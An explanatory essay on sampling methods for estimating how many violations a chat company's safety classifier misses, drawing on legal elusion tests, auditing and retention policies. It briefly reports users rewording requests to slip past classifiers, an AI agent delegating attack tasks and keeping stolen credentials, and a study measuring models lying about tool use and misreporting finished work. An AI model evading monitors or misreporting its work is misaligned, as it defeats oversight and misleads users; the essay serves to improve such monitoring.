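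A company can estimate the number of false negatives (FN) by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations. If it also knows the number of true positives (TP), it can convert any limit on FN into a limit on recall. Wei and colleagues used this method to place their keyword filter's recall between 29 and 38 percent.

The uncertainty in the result depends mostly on how many violations the sample contains, not on how many conversations people read. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size*, a two-part article published by ACEDS, an association for specialists in legal document review, gives an example. A lawyer reads 383 random documents and finds 8 relevant ones, 6 of which the software had picked out. The estimated recall is 75 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from 35 to 97 percent. A simple random sample of 2,000 conversations from the example week would also contain about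 eight violations, so the range would be about as wide.

### What a clean sample proves

Under the Neyman plan, reviewers read 875 conversations from group D, and in 84 percent of weeks they find no violations there. The 95 percent upper limit is then the violation rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)^875 = 0.05

This gives p = 0.34 percent, close to the 3.0 / 875 that an auditor would get from the Poisson factor. In a group of 900,000, that is about 3,080 violations, although the true number is 180. If the other groups are at their true values, recall could range from 44 percent (3,100 out of 7,080) to 78 percent (3,100 out of 4,000).

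The table shows how the limit changes with the number of clean reviews. The smallest sample is the one group D gets when the company gives 1,500 reviews to group B.

| Clean reviews in D | Upper limit on D's rate | Upper limit on D's violations | Lowest recall | Chance of a clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | 1.69% | 15,200 | 16% | 97% |
| 875 | 0.34% | 3,080 | 44% | 84% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 900 | 63% | 55% |
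| 15,000 | 0.02% | 180 | 74% | 5% |

Showing that group D's rate is below 0.02 percent takes about 15,000 reviews with no violations, which would use more than seven weeks of the whole budget. The attempt would probably fail in the example week, because the true rate is 0.02 percent and reviewers would find three violations on average in 15,000 conversations. The sample would have an 84 percent chance of containing no violations if the whole group contained only about ten.

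Smaller samples are more likely to turn up no missed conversations, which gives a company an incentive to review fewer. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of this incentive for anyone who tests their own search and reports only a single estimate of recall. Reporting an upper limit on what was missed removes much of the incentive, because 176 reviews that find nothing give a far higher limit than 875 that find nothing.

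### Combining limits from several strata

The company needs a limit on all the violations the classifier missed, in groups C and D together. The simplest case is a week in which both samples are clean. Each violation in group C lowers the chance of that result by more than one in group D does, because reviewers read 1 in 146 conversations from C and only 1 in 1,029 from D. In the worst case that still fits the data, all the missed violations are therefore in D:

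upper limit = 3.0 × the largest N / n among the groups

The limit for both groups together is about 3,080, the same as for D alone. Adding the two separate limits would give about 3,520, which is needlessly high.

In a typical week, however, reviewers find six violations in group C. The factor for six is 11.84, so the limit for C is about 1,730, and adding the limit for D gives 4,810. Each limit has 95 percent confidence, but the chance that both hold can be as low as about 90 percent. The sum may still cover the true total when one limit fails, but the company can't count on that. To have at least 95 percent confidence in the sum, it can use a 97.5 percent limit for each group, which raises the sum to about 5,700.

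Testing the groups jointly gives a smaller upper limit on missed violations. For every possible pair of totals in C and D, the company multiplies the chance of finding six or fewer violations in C by the chance of finding none in D. Under Fisher's method, it rejects the pair if the product is below 0.0087. Among the pairs not rejected, the largest combined total is about 5,350 violations, about 4,700 of them in D. With 3,100 flagged violations, this limit means that recall is at least 37 percent. The SUITE method for election audits also uses Fisher's method to combine evidence from different strata.

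A company that relied on the standard error would report a much more reassuring result. Suppose reviewers find 93 violations in group B, six in C and none in D. The estimated recall is 78 percent, and the usual formula based on the normal distribution gives a 95 percent range of 64 to 92 percent. Because reviewers found no violations in D, its sample adds nothing to the width of that range. If D held 2,000 violations, recall would be 52 percent, yet reviewers would still find none in one week out of seven, and the company could then report the same range.

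Webber tested nine ways of calculating a range for recall and found the normal approximation unreliable. He recommends a method based on simulation. For each group, the company adds half a violation and half a harmless conversation to the sample's counts, which yields a spread of plausible totals even when reviewers found no violations. A computer then picks a total for each group at random from its spread and calculates recall, repeating both steps 40,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the range.

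For the same week, the method gives a range of roughly 46 to 86 percent. This range is narrower than the joint limit would suggest because the method is designed to be right 95 percent of the time on average, not for every possible violation rate. A company tracking its classifier from week to week could reasonably use Webber's range. A company that wants to show an outsider that misses are below a stated number should use the joint limit.

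Recall estimates also have a bias that estimates of totals do not. In one of Webber's examples, true recall was 25 percent, but the average estimate from samples of 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents was 31 percent. Samples that happen to contain few missed documents raise the estimate by more than samples that happen to contain many lower it.

### How rare the real events are

The example week's violation rates are invented, but OpenAI has published real estimates of how many users show signs of crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among a million weekly users, that would be 700 and about 1,500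 people.

These are shares of users, not of conversations, and signs of distress are not policy violations. The unit matters when planning a sample. If every user held ten conversations a week and each user at risk showed signs in only one, 0.15 percent of users would correspond to 0.015 percent of conversations. If the signs appeared in all ten, the share of conversations would also be 0.15 percent. OpenAI also gives shares of messages, which are lower for both categories. About 0.01 percent of messages indicate psychosis or mania, and 0.05 percent contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thinking, which is a broader definition than OpenAI used for users.

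OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so uncommon, small differences in how it measures them can change the reported numbers significantly, and that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. One reason is that false alarms can outnumber real cases when events are this rare. Another is that samples vary by chance. If 0.01 percent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, reviewers would find none in a simple random sample of 2,000 messages about 82 percent of the time. Estimating that rate to within a fifth of its value, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 960,000 reviews. OpenAI does not explain in the post how it drew its samples or how wide its margins of error are. It says that it relies partly on tests built from deliberately difficult conversations, whose error rates do not represent ordinary use.

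### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have been sampling the unflagged part of document collections for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over those relevant to the other side's requests. In *technology-assisted review*, or TAR, software learns from lawyers' decisions and ranks the remaining documents, and the lawyers stop reading when few relevant ones appear. Lawyers call the unread documents the *null set*. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents it contains.

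In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced searchers stopped when they believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant documents, but they had found only 20 percent. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) recount that result in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* and put the typical elusion sample at 2,395 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives 2,399 and describes an "odd fixation" on that number. Both figures are based on the sample size needed for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95 percent confidence when half the documents are relevant.

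A court ordered such a test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, a 2018 case about prescription drug prices. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018) recounts that the two sides had agreed to search by keyword but disagreed about whether to test the results. The defendants argued that sampling the null set would be costly and burdensome, but offered no evidence. Judge Iain Johnston ordered a sample of about 2,400 documents, which gave a two-point margin of error, and required the defendants to hand over any relevant documents they found.

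A two-point margin is a poor guide to recall. Two percent of the unflagged conversations in the example week is 19,800, about 18 times the number of violations the classifier missed. The exact limit is much tighter when relevant items are rare, but the recall it implies depends on how many the search found. Suppose lawyers read 2,399 documents from a null set of a million and find nothing relevant. The null set could still contain about 1,250 relevant documents. Recall would be at least 80 percent if the search had found 5,000 relevant documents, but could be as low as 29 percent if it had found 500. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting a sample's size by its margin of error makes estimates of recall look more precise than they are.

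The second part of the ACEDS article starts from the lowest acceptable recall instead. To show recall of at least 70 percent, the chat company would have to show that it missed no more than about 1,330 violations. A random sample of about 2,240 unflagged conversations would be enough if it contained no violations, but with 1,080 violations among all the unflagged conversations, that would happen only 9 percent of the time. To have an even chance of showing 70 percent recall, the company would need to plan for finding some violations and read about 60,000 conversations. Stratifying the sample would reduce that number, but it would still be far more than a week's review budget.

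Another criticism is that the elusion test samples only the null set, so it misses relevant documents that a reviewer read and wrongly rejected. O'Halloran and colleagues compared the test with a blind check of samples from every part of a collection of 169,000 documents, including those that reviewers had already accepted or rejected. The elusion test's recall estimate was 16 to 36 percentage points higher in five of the six topics with both results, and 14 points lower in the sixth. Two members of the team had developed software that competed with the product whose recommended test they were criticising, but later evidence also supports the criticism.

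That evidence comes from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which Cameron describes in *Gen AI TAR*. A team of 24 people used TAR on 45,004 documents. Their elusion sample contained nothing relevant, so their estimated recall was 100 percent. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had classified them, and marked 73 as relevant. The team had found 64 percent of those. With only 73 relevant documents, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 53 to 74 percent, still far below 100.

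Some courts now require the broader check. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the United States District Court for the Northern District of Illinois specified a sample of 500 documents that reviewers had accepted, 500 they had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had read. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Multiplying each group's full size by the share of its sample that is relevant estimates how many relevant documents were found, wrongly rejected and never read. Recall is the number found divided by the total of all three. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, whose author advises plaintiffs, describes an invented case in which the elusion test alone gives a recall of 76 percent and the three samples together give 37 percent.

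In April 2025, a New Jersey court ordered the drug-benefit company Express Scripts to follow the same procedure, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). Express Scripts had wanted to leave out documents that had gone through its quality-control review. A flag that a reviewer dismissed is a chat company's equivalent of a rejected document, so the company should sample dismissed flags as well as unflagged conversations.

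The *Broiler Chicken* order treats an estimated recall of 70 to 80 percent as consistent with an adequate review, but not as proof of one. The content of the missed documents also matters, since duplicates of documents already found count for less than new information. The e-Discovery Team post goes further, saying that the search has failed if even one of the most important documents turns up in the sample. A chat company could apply the same rule to top-severity violations and examine the classifier at once if it finds one in group D, whatever the estimated total.

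A company might also use its sample to set the flagging threshold, for example by lowering it until the flags cover 80 percent of the sampled violations. True recall will then tend to be lower than 80 percent. Lewis and colleagues show this with a search that stops once it has found half of a random sample of relevant documents. With ten documents in the sample, the search finds on average only about 45 percent of all relevant documents. The company can avoid this problem by measuring recall on a fresh sample drawn after it has fixed the threshold.

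### People who stay below the threshold

Users may change their wording to avoid the classifier, whereas documents in a lawsuit stay the same during the search. Someone who rewords a request each time it triggers a warning can learn which wordings get past the classifier. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, review cannot catch a user who has learned this.

A user cannot learn which conversations random selection will pick. Under the Neyman plan, every conversation in group D has a 1 in 1,029 chance of review each week, whatever its wording. Someone who has ten low-scoring conversations a week has about a 40 percent chance that a reviewer will read at least one within a year. A user who aims for scores just below the threshold takes a bigger risk, because those conversations are in group C, where the chance is 1 in 146.

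These odds are too low to deter a determined individual, but they are high enough to expose a method that many people use. Suppose a new wording spreads and produces 1,000 violations a week in group D. Reviewers have a 62 percent chance of finding at least one in the first week and a 95 percent chance within three weeks. Once they find one, the company can search the whole log for similar conversations and retrain the classifier. If only 20 such conversations occur each week, reviewers would need about 36 weeks to have an even chance of finding one. The random sample is therefore a weak defence against a small group planning something very dangerous, and the company would need other sources of information, such as outside reports.

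### Reading conversations that nothing has marked as suspect

The same 1 in 1,029 chance applies to everyone else. Someone who has ten harmless, low-scoring conversations a week also has a 40 percent chance that a stranger will read at least one of them within a year. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and nothing in these conversations has given the company a reason to look.

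Under the Neyman plan, reviewers read 1,491 unflagged conversations a week, of which about six are violations. That is about 235 harmless conversations for each violation found, compared with about two in group B. In group D alone, the figure is about 5,000. The intrusion is hard to justify by the violations it catches. The better justification is that the company cannot otherwise know whether its classifier works, and a failing classifier may harm many more people than the sample exposes.

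The strength of that justification depends on the size of the log. With a billion conversations and the same 875 reviews in a proportionally larger group D, the company would learn the rate equally well, and the ten-conversation user's yearly risk would fall from 40 percent to about 0.05 percent. The chance of catching any particular evader would fall just as far. A very large company can therefore measure its classifier with little risk to each user's privacy, but it can't expect the same sample to catch individual evaders.

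The slower plan, with 300 reviews a week in groups C and D, also intrudes less on users' privacy, because reviewers read a fifth as many unflagged conversations each week. The company could remove names and other identifying details before the review, although a reviewer may need some of that context to judge what the user meant.

Legal document review offers only partial guidance, because the lawyers who read the null set usually work for the party that owns the documents, and the other side sees much less. In *O2COOL v. Deal Genius* (2023, available on FindLaw), the court ordered Deal Genius to hand over any relevant documents from its sample and to disclose the sizes of the null set and the sample. A chat company could likewise publish its counts and limits without revealing any conversation.

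Some promises to users may rule out random review, as Anthropic's rules for certain business customers might. A company could also let users opt out. That would protect the users who opted out, but the sample would provide no evidence about their conversations, and people with something to hide would have the most reason to opt out.

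## Whether the full population of conversations is known

Every calculation for the example week has assumed a complete log. The company needs a *sampling frame*, the list from which it can draw conversations, that includes every conversation the conclusion is about. It also needs the number of conversations in each stratum, because the stratified estimate multiplies a sample's violation rate by that number. If group D held 1,080,000 conversations but the company believed it held 900,000, its estimate for the group would be a sixth too low on average. Finally, the company has to know each conversation's inclusion probability, because the weighted estimate divides by it. A conversation missing from the list has an inclusion probability of zero, so weighting cannot correct for its absence.

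### How auditors look for missing records

An auditor checks that recorded sales are real by starting from the ledger and looking for the shipping document behind each entry. The auditor finds unrecorded sales by starting from the shipping documents and looking for each one in the ledger. Suppose a company shipped 1,000 orders and recorded only 900 sales. An auditor who examined all 900 entries could find every one correct and learn nothing about the other 100. A random sample of 60 shipping documents would include about six with no recorded sale, and the chance that it would include none is well under 1 percent.

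Auditors also use simpler checks, such as looking for gaps in invoice numbers and checking that the list they will sample adds up to the total in the ledger. These checks work well on computer logs. A server can number and count every request it handles, so a chat company can know exactly how many conversations it keeps, which many paper records don't allow. But if the list and the total both leave out the same conversations, they can agree even though the list is incomplete.

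Sometimes an auditor can't examine an item on the list, for instance because the paperwork is missing. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether treating such items as misstated would change their conclusion. If it wouldn't, they can leave the items unexamined. If the account would then appear materially misstated, they should consider other ways to get the evidence. They should also ask why they couldn't examine the items, since the reason may point to fraud.

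A chat company that followed this rule would nearly always need the other evidence. Suppose users delete nine of the 875 conversations in group D's sample before reviewers open them. Each one represents 1,029 conversations, so counting all nine as violations would add about 9,260 violations to the estimate, more than twice the true number in the whole log.

### What users delete

Zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses, is for businesses. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* notes that OpenAI's version does not apply to its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic also keeps conversations from its consumer plans. The gaps in consumer logs come mainly from deletion, because chats that users erase eventually leave the log unless a court orders the provider to keep them. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing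 OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts that in 2025, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased.

People who have broken the rules have more reason to delete their conversations, so deletion can make the estimated violation rate too low. It would have little effect on the estimate if it were unrelated to violations. Suppose that in the example week users delete 40 percent of the violations and 10 percent of the harmless conversations before the company draws its sample. The log then holds 2,508 violations among about 899,000 conversations, a rate of 0.28 percent instead of 0.42 percent. Reviewers would get the lower figure even if they read every remaining conversation.

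### What companies never keep

Business traffic is the larger problem. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised eligible business customers that it would keep offering zero retention with its most capable models. The only stated exception is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report them.

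The same post previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related requests. The conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with encryption keys that only the customer controls. When the automated system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type and severity of the activity, but its employees do not see the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

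Anthropic had taken the opposite position with its 30-day retention rule for its strongest models, in force since 9 June 2026. In a risk report that August, it acknowledged that customers would dislike the rule and that it could lose business, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Bloomberg reported on 20 August that Anthropic planned to soften the rule with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the scheme that sends flags to the customer's own reviewers, and Anthropic announced the scheme on 1 September. The data would still be kept for automated systems to search, but customers could store it in their own cloud accounts.

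OpenAI's guide for developers now lists Private Safety Processing among its retention options and refers to a technical white paper. Anthropic's scheme was in public beta by 25 November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). Neither Anthropic's employees nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations, and the alerts that customers receive contain no prompts or responses. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic extended the 30-day rule to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention until they can move to the new scheme.

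The table shows what each arrangement leaves for a sample. It omits exceptions required by law.

| Arrangement | What remains | Who at the provider can read it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for developers | Monitoring logs, for up to 30 days | Staff may review flagged content |
| OpenAI, zero retention | No conversations | Nobody |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing with zero retention | Conversations in the customer's storage | Nobody |
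| OpenAI, "Private Retention" | Encrypted conversations on OpenAI's servers | Nobody |
| OpenAI, "Safety Retention" | Only conversations that classifiers flag | Staff may review them |
| Anthropic, strongest models by default | All conversations, for 30 days | Approved reviewers, for instance after a flag |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Conversations in the customer's storage | Nobody |

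OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention on a zero-retention customer for particular models, after giving written notice. Safety Retention lets people read conversations, but it is worse than Private Retention for measuring recall because the unflagged conversations no longer exist.

Some of Anthropic's rules have the same effect. According to its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years under a zero-retention contract, while unflagged sessions disappear at once. Under the 30-day rule, the full record exists for a month, after which mostly flagged conversations remain. A company with such a rule would have to draw its sample every week, because by the end of a five-week measuring period most of the first week's unflagged conversations would be gone.

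According to OpenAI's guide, the company may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" from some traffic under Private Retention for automated safety review. If OpenAI draws that sample at random, it could estimate how many violations the classifiers miss, but a model would have to judge the requests because people can't read the text.

### What a gap does to the estimate

Suppose the example week's log of 1,000,000 conversations is only 80 percent of the company's traffic, and another 250,000 conversations came from customers with zero retention. The rate in the log is 0.418 percent. The company knows nothing about the rest, where the rate could be anything from zero to 100 percent:

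lowest overall rate = 0.8 × 0.418% + 0.2 × 0% = 0.33%

highest overall rate = 0.8 × 0.418% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.3%

The total number of violations could be anywhere from 4,180 to 254,180 because some conversations are missing from the log. That range is far wider than the 95 percent margin of error from sampling, which was about 1,200 under the Neyman plan. Reviewing more of the logged conversations, or even all of them, would not narrow the range.

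No one would expect all 250,000 unsampled conversations to be violations, but the evidence against it has to come from outside the log. The company should state its assumptions about these conversations. The next table gives several possibilities, ignoring sampling error in the log.

| What the company assumes or learns | Violations among the 250,000 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 250,000 | 0.33% to 20.3% |
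| Rate is at most ten times the log's | 0 to 10,450 | 0.33% to 1.17% |
| Rate is between a third of the log's and three times as high | 348 to 3,135 | 0.36% to 0.59% |
| Rate is the same as the log's | 1,045 | 0.42% |
| Rate is the same for conversations with similar scores | 298 | 0.36% |
| Customers review a random 3,000 and find no violations | 0 to 250 | 0.33% to 0.35% |

Assuming that businesses with zero retention break the rules at the same rate as the general public is convenient but hard to defend. A bank's employees may break the rules less often than consumers do, but attackers who steal a business's credentials may choose an account because the provider keeps no record of its conversations.

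The assumption about scores is more plausible. A classifier can score a conversation as it happens, and the company can count it without keeping the text. Suppose the counts for the unsampled traffic are 10 conversations in group A, 490 in B, 9,500 in C and 240,000 in D. Applying the log's violation rates gives an estimate of 298 violations. This corrects for businesses having fewer high-scoring conversations, but it still assumes that conversations with the same score are equally likely to be violations everywhere. A security firm that tests its clients' networks might produce many high scores and no violations.

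The last row relies on evidence rather than an assumption. Customers who store their own conversations could have their staff review a random sample under the provider's policy and report only the counts. If they reviewed 3,000 conversations in total and found no violations, the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate in the unsampled traffic would be 3.0 / 3,000, or 0.1 percent. This would reduce the highest overall rate from 20.3 to 0.35 percent. Even 300 reviews without a violation would reduce it to 0.53 percent. The customers would all have to apply the policy in the same way, and some might not report violations that embarrass them. Still, 3,000 reviews shared among many customers is little work for such a large reduction.

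A company that can't get this evidence can limit its conclusion to the conversations it sampled from. A good sample can support the claim that 0.42 percent of retained conversations were violations, but the claim is misleading if readers take it to cover all of the company's traffic.

### Public chats as a stand-in

Researchers outside a chat company can't sample any of its private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether public conversations could take its place. They work at OpenAI, so they could compare predictions from the public conversations with private data.

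The public conversations came from WildChat, about a million chats collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll took a random sample of roughly 100,000 and had each of five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to every conversation. An LLM judge then looked for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or lying about using tools. For comparison, they estimated how often the same behaviours occurred in real use from about 200,000 or more private conversations per model.

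For three of the models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the rates predicted from public chats were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. A behaviour predicted to occur at 0.03 percent might really occur at 0.01 or 0.09 percent. Across the whole study, 95 percent of predictions were within a factor of about 11. The predictions can separate common failures from rare ones, since the rates covered four orders of magnitude, but they are too rough to show whether a problem had doubled.

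In six categories linked to agents, including misreporting finished work and inventing facts, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. WildChat contains few of the long tasks with tools in which these failures occur. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

Even so, a sample of 100,000 can miss rare behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll note that a behaviour must occur at a true rate of about 0.003 percent for the sample to have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case. This rate is the auditor's factor of 3.0 divided by 100,000.

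Public chats are probably a worse guide to violations by users, which the example week concerns, than to the model behavior that the test measured. People who agreed to publish their conversations had good reason not to ask for help with a crime. Using newer models to rewrite the last reply can't correct for this, because the user's request stays the same.

If a stand-in were as accurate for zero-retention traffic as WildChat was on average, the company could use the table's row for a threefold error either way. Allowing for an elevenfold error would widen the range to 0.34–1.25 percent. Both ranges are far better than an upper limit of 20.3 percent. But many zero-retention customers are businesses that run agents, and the public chats failed as a stand-in for agent traffic.

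### Drawing a sample before the log is complete

A company that waits until the end of the week to draw its sample loses the conversations that users delete in the meantime. But if it samples conversations as they arrive, it does not yet know how many there will be. *Reservoir sampling* solves this by keeping a sample of fixed size and updating it throughout the week.

Suppose group D's sample holds n = 875 conversations. The system starts with the first 875 that arrive. It adds each later conversation, number t, with probability n / t, and removes one of those already in the sample at random to make room. The 1,000th conversation therefore enters with probability 87.5 percent, and the 10,000th with probability 8.75 percent.

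Early conversations enter more easily, but they also face more chances of removal. A conversation already in the sample loses its place to conversation t + 1 with probability n / (t + 1) × 1 / n, which is 1 / (t + 1). It survives with probability t / (t + 1). The chance that conversation t enters and survives to the end of a week with N conversations is:

(n / t) × t / (t + 1) × (t + 1) / (t + 2) × … × (N − 1) / N = n / N

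Everything cancels except n / N. Each of group D's 900,000 conversations has the same 1 in 1,029 chance of being in the sample at the end of the week. The system does not need the total in advance because it counts conversations as they arrive, and the final count is the N used in the estimate. Pinterest's single-pass method is a version of this procedure for unequal chances.

The company would run a separate reservoir for each stratum. Over the week, about 6,900 conversations from group D would spend some time in the sample, but the sample would never hold more than 875 of them at once. Reviewers should wait until the week ends, because the system might still remove any conversation they read earlier. If they read one early and found a violation, the company could act on it, but should leave the conversation out of the estimate if the system later removed it from the sample.

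A user may still delete a conversation after it has entered the reservoir. If the company then has to erase the text, it should record the conversation as missing, as an auditor would with a lost invoice, and not replace it with another. If the company is allowed to keep the classifier's score, that gives some indication of what was lost.

Reservoir sampling doesn't work under zero retention, because holding even one conversation until Friday breaks the promise to retain nothing. A reservoir in the customer's own storage would avoid this, and the customer's staff could review the sample.

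### Outside checks

An outsider has little reason to trust a company's statement that its log is complete. Accountants have checked content moderation figures before. In 2022, Meta published an assessment by the accounting firm EY, which concluded that the figures in Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 were fairly stated. In such an assessment, accountants check the figures against the company's own definitions and examine the controls over how the figures are produced. They do not judge whether the definitions are right, or whether a reviewer should have judged a particular post differently.

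Chat companies have turned to AI researchers instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. These groups know more than accountants about how models fail, but testing whether records are complete is closer to an accountant's usual work. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two companies' retention plans in August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

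An outside checker could test whether the log is complete as an auditor would, by starting from a record made for another purpose. Developers pay for models by the token, so the checker can use bills as an auditor uses shipping documents. If developers paid for 5 billion tokens in a week and the log contained 4 billion, a fifth of the paid tokens would be missing. The missing share of conversations might be larger or smaller, since some conversations are much longer than others.

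The checker could also send test conversations through ordinary accounts and then look for them in the log. A checker who sent 300 and found them all could be 95 percent confident that the log was missing less than 1 percent of traffic of that kind. The company must not be able to recognise the tests, and the checker would have to repeat them for each way of reaching the model, because a log that is complete for the app could still be missing many conversations from developers.

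### Choosing what to count

A count is exact only if the company has decided what it is counting. The example week uses conversations, but the company could also count messages, accounts or agent runs. Suppose its 1,000,000 conversations contain 10 million messages and come from 200,000 accounts. Suppose also that each violating conversation has two violating messages, and that each account involved has two violating conversations. The same behaviour then produces very different rates:

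| Unit | Total | In violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 10,000,000 | 8,360 | 0.08% |
| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 4,180 | 0.42% |
| Account | 200,000 | 2,090 | 1.05% |

A company that wanted to look safe could report the rate of problems per message, while a critic could quote the rate per account, and both figures would be correct. Changing the unit between reports could hide a large change in behaviour, so the company should use the same unit in every report.

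Messages are easy to list and count, but a reviewer often can't judge one without reading those around it. Accounts suit enforcement because companies ban accounts, but reviewing one may mean reading months of conversations, and a person may have several accounts. The conversation is a reasonable compromise for an app in which users open and name their chats.

Conversations are harder to identify in developers' traffic because their software often sends the whole conversation so far with each new message. A ten-message exchange can therefore reach the provider as ten overlapping requests. If the provider samples requests and has reviewers read the conversation behind each one, this exchange has ten chances of selection. The provider can correct for that by dividing the conversation's weight by its number of requests, but only if it can tell which requests belong together, which it may not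 be able to do with zero retention.

Agents make the boundaries even harder to draw. Pogorelec describes an operation, documented by Anthropic in September 2026, that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation could count as one violation, or as one for each agent, session or target. For agents, the best unit is probably the whole task that a person started, including any work delegated to other agents. The company would need to give each task an identifier and pass it to every agent involved, because reviewers can't reliably piece the task together afterwards.

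The company also needs a rule for conversations that continue from one week into the next. It could assign each one to the week of its first message or the week of its last. Either rule works if the company uses it for both the count and the sample. But with the first-message rule, a user can open a harmless chat on Monday, wait until reviewers have finished with that week, and then ask for something dangerous in the same chat. The last-message rule avoids this, but the company has to wait for a conversation to stop receiving messages before assigning it to a week.

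## Whether selection is independent when conversations are linked

The usual formulas for both audit methods can still apply when conversations are linked, because they assume *independent selection*, not *independent items*. Selection is independent if drawing one conversation doesn't change the chance of drawing another. The company controls this because it makes the random draw. Items are independent if learning that one conversation is a violation doesn't change the probability that another is. Conversations in a chat log are plainly not independent in this sense, and the company can't make them so, because one person may hold dozens of conversations, many users may paste in the same template, and one operator may run a campaign through hundreds of accounts.

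### One operator behind most of the violations

Suppose 600 of group C's 900 violations come from one operator. Under the Neyman plan, reviewers read a random 616 of the group's 90,000 conversations. Every conversation has the same 1 in 146 chance of selection, whoever wrote it, so reviewers find on average about four of the operator's violations and two from other people. A sample with six violations gives an estimate of about 877, and over many samples the estimates average 900.

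The standard error does not change either. For group C it is N × S / √n, or about 361 violations. It depends on the size of the group, the number of violations and the number of reviews, so it would be the same if 600 different people had written the operator's 600 violations.

In *Design-based, model-based, and model-assisted approach for sampling and inference*, a textbook chapter about sampling soil and other spatial data, Brus demonstrates the difference with a simulation. Brus drew two random points from the same map 1,000 times. The values at the two points were uncorrelated, even though neighbouring points on the map were alike. When Brus instead fixed two points 10 metres apart and generated 1,000 different maps, the values were correlated. Sampling a finished log is like the first experiment, because the conversations stay the same and only the draw varies. A random sample used to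 estimate the total for a fixed log needs no correction for similarity between conversations, although some spatial statisticians argue that similar items always make a sample less informative.

The links between conversations do affect what the company should do about the result. Six violations might suggest a widespread problem, even though banning one operator could remove two-thirds of it. Reviewers would draw at least two of the operator's violations in about 92 percent of weeks, so they would often have a chance to notice the shared wording.

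### Reading whole accounts

Links reduce precision when the company draws accounts instead of conversations. Drawing groups of items and then reading several items in each is called *cluster sampling*. If reviewers read ten conversations in each of 180 random accounts, they read 1,800 conversations but make only 180 independent draws. For accounts of equal size, the design effect is approximately:

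design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of conversations read per account, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, which measures how alike conversations from the same account are. The formula adds each conversation's own variance to its covariances with the other m − 1, each of which is ρ times that variance. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 1,800 reviews are about as informative as 486 independent ones. That number would be 1,800 if ρ were 0 and 180 if ρ were 1, because reviewers could then tell from the first conversation in each account what they would find in the other nine.

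When violations are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second conversation from an account is a violation, given that the first one is. Suppose each account in the example week has five conversations, and each account that breaks the rules has two violations. After one violation is found, one of the account's other four conversations is also a violation, so ρ is about 0.25 and reading whole accounts has a design effect of about 2.

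If a sample of 1,800 reviews contains no violations, dividing the auditor's factor of 3.0 by 1,800 would give an upper limit of 0.17 percent. But such a sample provides no information about ρ. If some accounts contain only violations, the safe limit is 3.0 / 180, or 1.7 percent.

Reading several conversations per account can still save time, because a reviewer has to learn each user's history only once. Suppose learning the history takes as long as reading four conversations. The table compares three plans that take the same total time, assuming ρ = 0.3.

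| Conversations per account | Accounts | Conversations read | Design effect | Worth in independent reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 504 | 504 | 1.0 | 504 |
| 3 | 360 | 1,080 | 1.6 | 675 |
| 10 | 180 | 1,800 | 3.7 | 486 |

Reviewing three conversations per account is the best choice here. In general, the best number is about √(c × (1 − ρ) / ρ), where c is the time needed to learn an account's history divided by the time needed to read one conversation.

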